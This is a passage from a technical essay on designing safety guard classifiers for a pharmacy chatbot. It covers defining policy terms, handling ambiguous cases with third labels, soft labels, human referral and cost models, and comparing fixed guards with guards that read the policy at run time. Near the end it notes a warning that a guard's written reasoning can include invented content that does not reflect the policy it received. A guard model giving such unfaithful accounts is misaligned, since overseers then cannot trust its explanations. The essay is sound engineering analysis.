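Controlled languages take effort to learn, and Fuchs and Schwitter accept that people need training before they can use Attempto. The machinery company Caterpillar introduced a controlled English for its service manuals in 1971 and abandoned it in 1982, partly because it couldn't enforce the guidelines in its writers' documents. EARS is much easier to learn, and the pharmacy's manager might not need to learn it at all, because a colleague or a model could draft the rules and leave the manager to answer questions and check the result. If a model interprets "unless" too narrowly, its draft will contain a ban on health advice with no exceptions, which is much easier to notice in a list of four rules than in thousands of training examples.

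Longer policies also create more conflicts. EARS doesn't prevent them, since two well-formed rules can require opposite verdicts on the same reply. The pharmacy's new rules avoid this because three of them only block and the fourth applies only when the others don't. This would no longer work if the manager added a rule that some replies must always be allowed, and the policy would then need an order of priority. When the rules are in code, software can list every combination of facts on which two of them conflict, but it can't detect when people disagree about whether a particular reply counts as health advice.

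The more serious objection is that a precise rule can still be wrong. Suppose a customer asks how much cough syrup to take. The chatbot asks how old they are, and the customer replies "34". This latest message doesn't ask for anything, so under the new definition of "requested" the chatbot's answer is unrequested health advice, and the guard blocks it. The old policy might well have produced the right label here, because a generator that applied "unless" broadly would probably have treated the customer's original question as still open. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the same warning about its fixed rules, which the software will apply "faithfully and wrongly" if they don't match the institution's practice.

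But the pharmacy can find this mistake by reading the definition alongside a few sample conversations. It can then replace "the customer's latest message asks" with "the customer has asked during the conversation", recompute the labels and retrain the guard. The new wording might be too permissive, since one question would permit advice on the same subject much later, but the manager can see that problem too. If a generator had applied the first definition without stating it, the only evidence of the mistake would be wrong labels in the training data.

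Lawmakers can leave words vague because courts interpret them later. In a synthetic-data pipeline, the generator interprets the vague words in a policy. Defining those words lets the manager decide what they mean.

A mistake in a written rule still does harm if nobody looks for it. The manager could easily approve all four rules without thinking of the customer who answers "34", because the definition of "requested" sounds reasonable by itself. Checking the rules against sample conversations is a better test than just reading the rules. The samples should include conversations with several turns, customers who mention their age halfway through, and replies that combine advice with a recommendation.

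## Handling cases the policy does not settle

Even the rewritten pharmacy policy doesn't settle how to classify some messages. Suppose a customer asks when an order of iron tablets will arrive. The chatbot gives the date and adds, "Most people take this one with food." The package doesn't mention food, so the exclusion for printed directions doesn't apply. The guard should allow the remark if it is a general fact about a product, but rule 1 blocks it if it is a tactful instruction, because it is then health advice that the customer didn't request.

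The manager could settle this remark by adding a sentence to the policy, but others like it will come up. Customers will also ask for things nobody foresaw, such as a nightly reminder to take a tablet. The manager may also have put off some decisions.

### Asking for a ruling

The simplest remedy is to ask the person who sets the policy. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that arranges seminar speakers and checks whether the user's policies cover each incoming message. When a speaker asks to present over Zoom and no policy mentions remote talks, the assistant asks the user what to do, then adds the answer to the policies. The check is a GPT-4o prompt and can miss a gap, so the paper's claim that the assistant never resolves an ambiguous or novel situation by itself is too strong. But it is sensible to ask a model directly whether the policies cover a case, since Su and Cardie's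 models rarely pointed out an ambiguity unprompted.

For a fixed-policy guard, a ruling has to be turned into training data. If the manager decides that the food remark is a general fact, the generator can produce fifty similar remarks labelled "allow". The generator then needs a criterion for what counts as similar. "Most people take two of these" has the same form, but the manager may want to block it because it gives a dose. The manager should therefore also rule on a few close variants.

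Some systems decide directly from past rulings. In *Case as Judge* (2026), each stored case that is similar enough to a new message counts as one vote, and a policy change requires relabelling stored cases instead of retraining a model. This might suit a manager who finds it easier to judge examples than to write definitions. But the pharmacy allows advice to a customer who asked for it and blocks the same advice to one who didn't. The two exchanges may share nearly every word, so a similarity measure could miss the difference. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) has a language model reason about whether each past decision is relevant to the new case. This could catch the difference, but a model would then be interpreting the rulings.

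### A third label or a graded score

A guard can also mark messages as doubtful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a guard from Alibaba's model team that has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", for content that applications might treat differently. The operator treats controversial messages as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Qwen had few examples of the middle label, "controversial", so it created them from disagreements between models. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, which made one stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and examples that the two models labelled differently became "controversial".

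This finds borderline cases cheaply, but it can't find a misreading that runs through all the labels, such as the narrow reading of "unless".

Qwen tested the effect of the extra label on a guard with four billion parameters. These are some of its F1 scores on public benchmarks of user prompts:

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
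| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

The right mode helps a lot on the first three benchmarks, but the wrong one does worse than having no third label. Qwen's headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, which gives its largest guard 90.0 on English prompts. Using either mode throughout gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guard, PolyGuard. The 90.0 is fair for an operator who already knows how strict to be.

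*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk score from 0 to 100, so the operator can set the cut-off anywhere in that range. Its training examples were scored by a language model against a rubric with five levels of severity. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) also makes sensitivity adjustable, with a separate setting for each request.

FlexGuard scored higher because of those graded labels. Its average F1 on prompts was 81.8%, compared with 64.3% for a guard trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, with its threshold tuned for each of three levels of strictness. A version trained on random scores that only had to fit the two labels reached 64.6%. An operator therefore can't get a useful scale just by moving the threshold of an ordinary guard.

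FlexGuard's F1 fell from 84.0% under the strictest standard to 78.3% under the loosest, while Qwen3Guard's fell from 83.0% to 67.1%. Part of each drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of messages that count as unsafe, which is half under the strict standard but only a quarter under the loose one. A guard that flagged everything would drop from 67% to 40%. Under the loosest standard, FlexGuard's 11-point lead on the same messages is still substantial, although it had the advantage of learning from the rubric that defines the test's levels.

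A graded score would suit "health advice", because the manager could try one cut-off and change it later. It wouldn't help the manager choose between separate readings of the policy, such as whether a request made earlier in the conversation still counts.

### Training on the spread of labels

Suppose ten employees label the food remark and four vote to block it. A majority vote records "allow" and discards the four votes to block. A soft label keeps them by setting the training target to 0.4, so the guard learns to give the remark a 40% probability of being a violation. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their votes is a much better target than any one person's vote. Entering the ten votes as ten separate examples should lead to the same estimate. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) studies how the two methods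 differ in training.

When a guard learns how annotators' votes are split, someone still has to choose the percentage at which it flags a text. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a family of Polish safety classifiers, learns the percentage of annotators who put a text in each category. In testing, a text belongs to a category if at least 60% of annotators chose it, but the guard flags the text if its estimate passes 50%. A guard that had learned the percentages perfectly would therefore flag a text when 55% of annotators chose the category, and this would count as a mistake in testing.

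Soft labels also need several people who judge independently, and model labellers are a poor substitute because they tend to share misreadings. The spread of judgements is not always the right target either. If the manager has a definite view and four employees misunderstood the definition, a soft label trains the guard to give uncertain scores on a settled question.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) includes a model with a separate output for each annotator. In an adaptation the paper doesn't test, an operator could give each reading of the policy its own output, trained on labels that follow that reading. The manager could then switch from the narrow reading of "unless" to the wide one without retraining.

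### Sending the case to a person

Referring doubtful messages to a person works only if the guard is less confident when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this with six small, general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least sure about, as if people would handle them, and measured the errors in the rest. The error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong.

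All six models were overconfident. Rescaling their confidence scores corrected much of this but didn't change which items ranked as least certain, so it wouldn't improve the choice of cases to refer.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict when a moderating model is wrong. The moderating model can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with inconclusive evidence go to a senior reviewer, while those with an inconclusive definition prompt a change to the guidelines. The pharmacy needs the same distinction, because a pharmacist can judge an unclear message but only the manager can fill a gap in the policy.

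In one test with GPT-4o-mini, 331 of about 900 cases went to people when referral was based on the model's own confidence, and 148 did when it was based on a trained predictor. Bachar and colleagues report costs of $132 for referral by confidence, $38 for referral by the predictor, and $127 for trusting the model every time.

The comparison with trusting the model is misleading because the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving out the cost of the error and then by subtracting it. A review is assumed to cost about 64% as much as an error, so referral saves money only if more than 64% of the referred cases are errors. The reported figures imply that roughly 100 of the 148 referred cases were errors, which makes the real saving less than 10%. The trained predictor was still far better than raw confidence at choosing which cases to refer.

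Confidence scores can't reveal a misreading that the guard has learned well, such as the narrow reading of "unless", so the pharmacy should also check a random sample of high-confidence decisions.

### What one remark costs the pharmacy

Let p be the probability that the manager would want to block a message, B the cost of a wrong block, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a referral. The expected costs are:

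- allow: pM
- block: (1 − p)B
- refer: R

Suppose a wrong block costs $1 in lost goodwill (B), a miss costs $4 (M), and a referral costs 50 cents of a pharmacist's time. If p is the probability that a request should be blocked, allowing it is cheapest when p is below 12.5%, blocking it is cheapest when p is above 50%, and referring it is cheapest in between. Without referral, the guard should block whenever p exceeds B/(B + M), or 20%. At 20%, allowing and blocking each have an expected cost of 80 cents, so a referral that cost more than that would never be worthwhile.

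Suppose that p is 40% for the food remark, in line with the employees' votes, that the chatbot makes such remarks 200 times a month, and that asking the manager and retraining the guard costs $20.

| Approach | Result | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Third label, loose mode | the guard allows all 200 | $320 a month |
| Third label, strict mode | the guard blocks all 200 | $120 a month |
| Soft label, threshold at 20% | the guard blocks all 200 | $120 a month |
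| Referral | a pharmacist decides each time | $100 a month |
| Ruling | the manager decides once | $20 once |

At the usual 50% threshold, a guard trained on the soft label would allow all 200 remarks. The referral figure depends on every pharmacist knowing what the manager would want, and some may not.

The ruling is cheapest because the remark keeps coming up. For a question that arises twice a year, two referrals would cost $1.

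### Guards that read the policy at run time

A guard that reads the policy at run time can apply a ruling as soon as somebody adds it to the text. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a tool that checks prompts to coding agents for sensitive data, developers test the policy on one set of prompts, sort the mistakes, edit the policy and test again. They stop when two rounds in a row bring less than 1% improvement, then freeze the text and evaluate it once on held-out prompts. Retesting matters because, as *Case as Judge* warns, a small change in a policy's wording can alter the decision on the same message.

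In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guards on 40,000 different policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, combined the rules into policies, and paired the policies with simulated conversations. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because models judge single rules more reliably. On 543 test conversations with new rules, the largest DynaGuard model had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for LlamaGuard3, which Meta trained on fixed categories of harm.

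These scores don't show how DynaGuard handles ambiguity, because Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from the training data and tried to make the test unambiguous. Their annotators agreed on all 25 test conversations they checked.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard a harder test, with several policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.2% for GPT-5. These figures understate how accurate the models are on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

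A guard that reads the policy at run time still has to interpret it. Given the pharmacy's original policy, it must determine whether the "unless" exception covers health advice, and its answer could differ for two customers who phrase the same question differently. The manager can at least read the guard's reasoning, and ten explanations that all leave out the exception would strongly suggest that the guard isn't applying it. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model received.

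### Guards that overfit their training policies

A guard can still rely on the policies it was trained on when the prompt contains a different one. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared five guards with general-purpose models from the same families, always including the policy in the prompt. When the policy changed from familiar safety categories to financial services rules, Llama-Guard-3-8B's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.65, while its general-purpose counterpart's fell from 0.83 to 0.81. On the financial rules, four of the five guards did worse than their counterparts.

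Augmented Policy Training varies the policy during training so that the guard has to pay attention to it. The method changes the training examples in two ways:

- **Category deletion** removes one to five risk categories from the policy at random. If the message is a violation, at least one category that it breaks stays in.
- **Guideline editing** starts from an allowed message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites a rule, or adds a category, so that the policy now forbids the message, and the label changes to match. If the message is plainly harmless, the policy and label stay the same.

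Liu and colleagues trained two small models on the same safety data with and without these changes. The table shows their F1 scores for deciding whether a prompt is a violation.

| Training | Llama 1B, familiar policy | Llama 1B, financial policy | Gemma 2B, familiar policy | Gemma 2B, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
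| Augmented | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The method greatly improved Llama's performance on the new policy, but for Gemma it mostly repaired the damage from ordinary training. The models were much worse at naming the rule that a prompt broke. On the financial policy, ordinary training cut Llama's F1 on this task from 0.19 to 0.02, and augmented training raised it to 0.39.

The two changes work best together. In tests with Llama on the financial policy, category deletion alone gave an F1 of 0.77. Guideline editing only turns allowed messages into violations, so the model trained with it alone learned to flag everything and scored 0.67. Repeating the original examples to match the size of the augmented data also gave 0.67, so the gain didn't come from having more data.

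Editing the pharmacy's policy may therefore change a run-time guard's behaviour less than the manager expects. Augmented training should help, but it doesn't address ambiguous policies. Claude decides which messages an edited rule forbids, so the guard learns Claude's reading of that rule.

### Choosing between the two designs

Neither design is always more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on plenty of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and BARRED makes a similar case for small guards trained on one policy. That advantage depends on the labels following the policy's intended reading. Guards that read the policy at run time are safer for a new or changing policy, especially if they were trained on many conflicting policies, as CoPE was.

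Fixed guards are usually faster and use less compute. Chua and colleagues' off-topic guard takes about 0.03 seconds per message, and Anthropic's second system adds roughly 1% to compute. OpenAI has used up to 16% of total compute for safety reasoning in some recent launches. These figures come from very different systems, so the comparison is rough.

Guards can run faster if they skip the written reasoning. Skipping it lowered the largest DynaGuard's F1 on new rules by only 0.6 points, although *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning guards did 3–4% better on custom policies. *LPG* (2026) tries to keep the benefit of reasoning by having the guard reason in its internal states instead of in text.

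Run-time guards are much easier to correct than fixed guards, which need new examples and retraining. If the manager rules on the food remark, somebody can edit the run-time guard's policy and rerun the tests the same day. Clear definitions and restricted wording help with both designs.

Operators can also combine classifiers with reasoning models. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then has a reasoning model review it. The classifiers have to miss very little, because the reasoning model reviews only what they pick out.

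A pharmacy with modest traffic could instead use a run-time guard while the manager is still making rulings. Once new rulings become rare, it could train a fixed guard on real customer messages labelled under the settled policy, and would need much less synthetic data.
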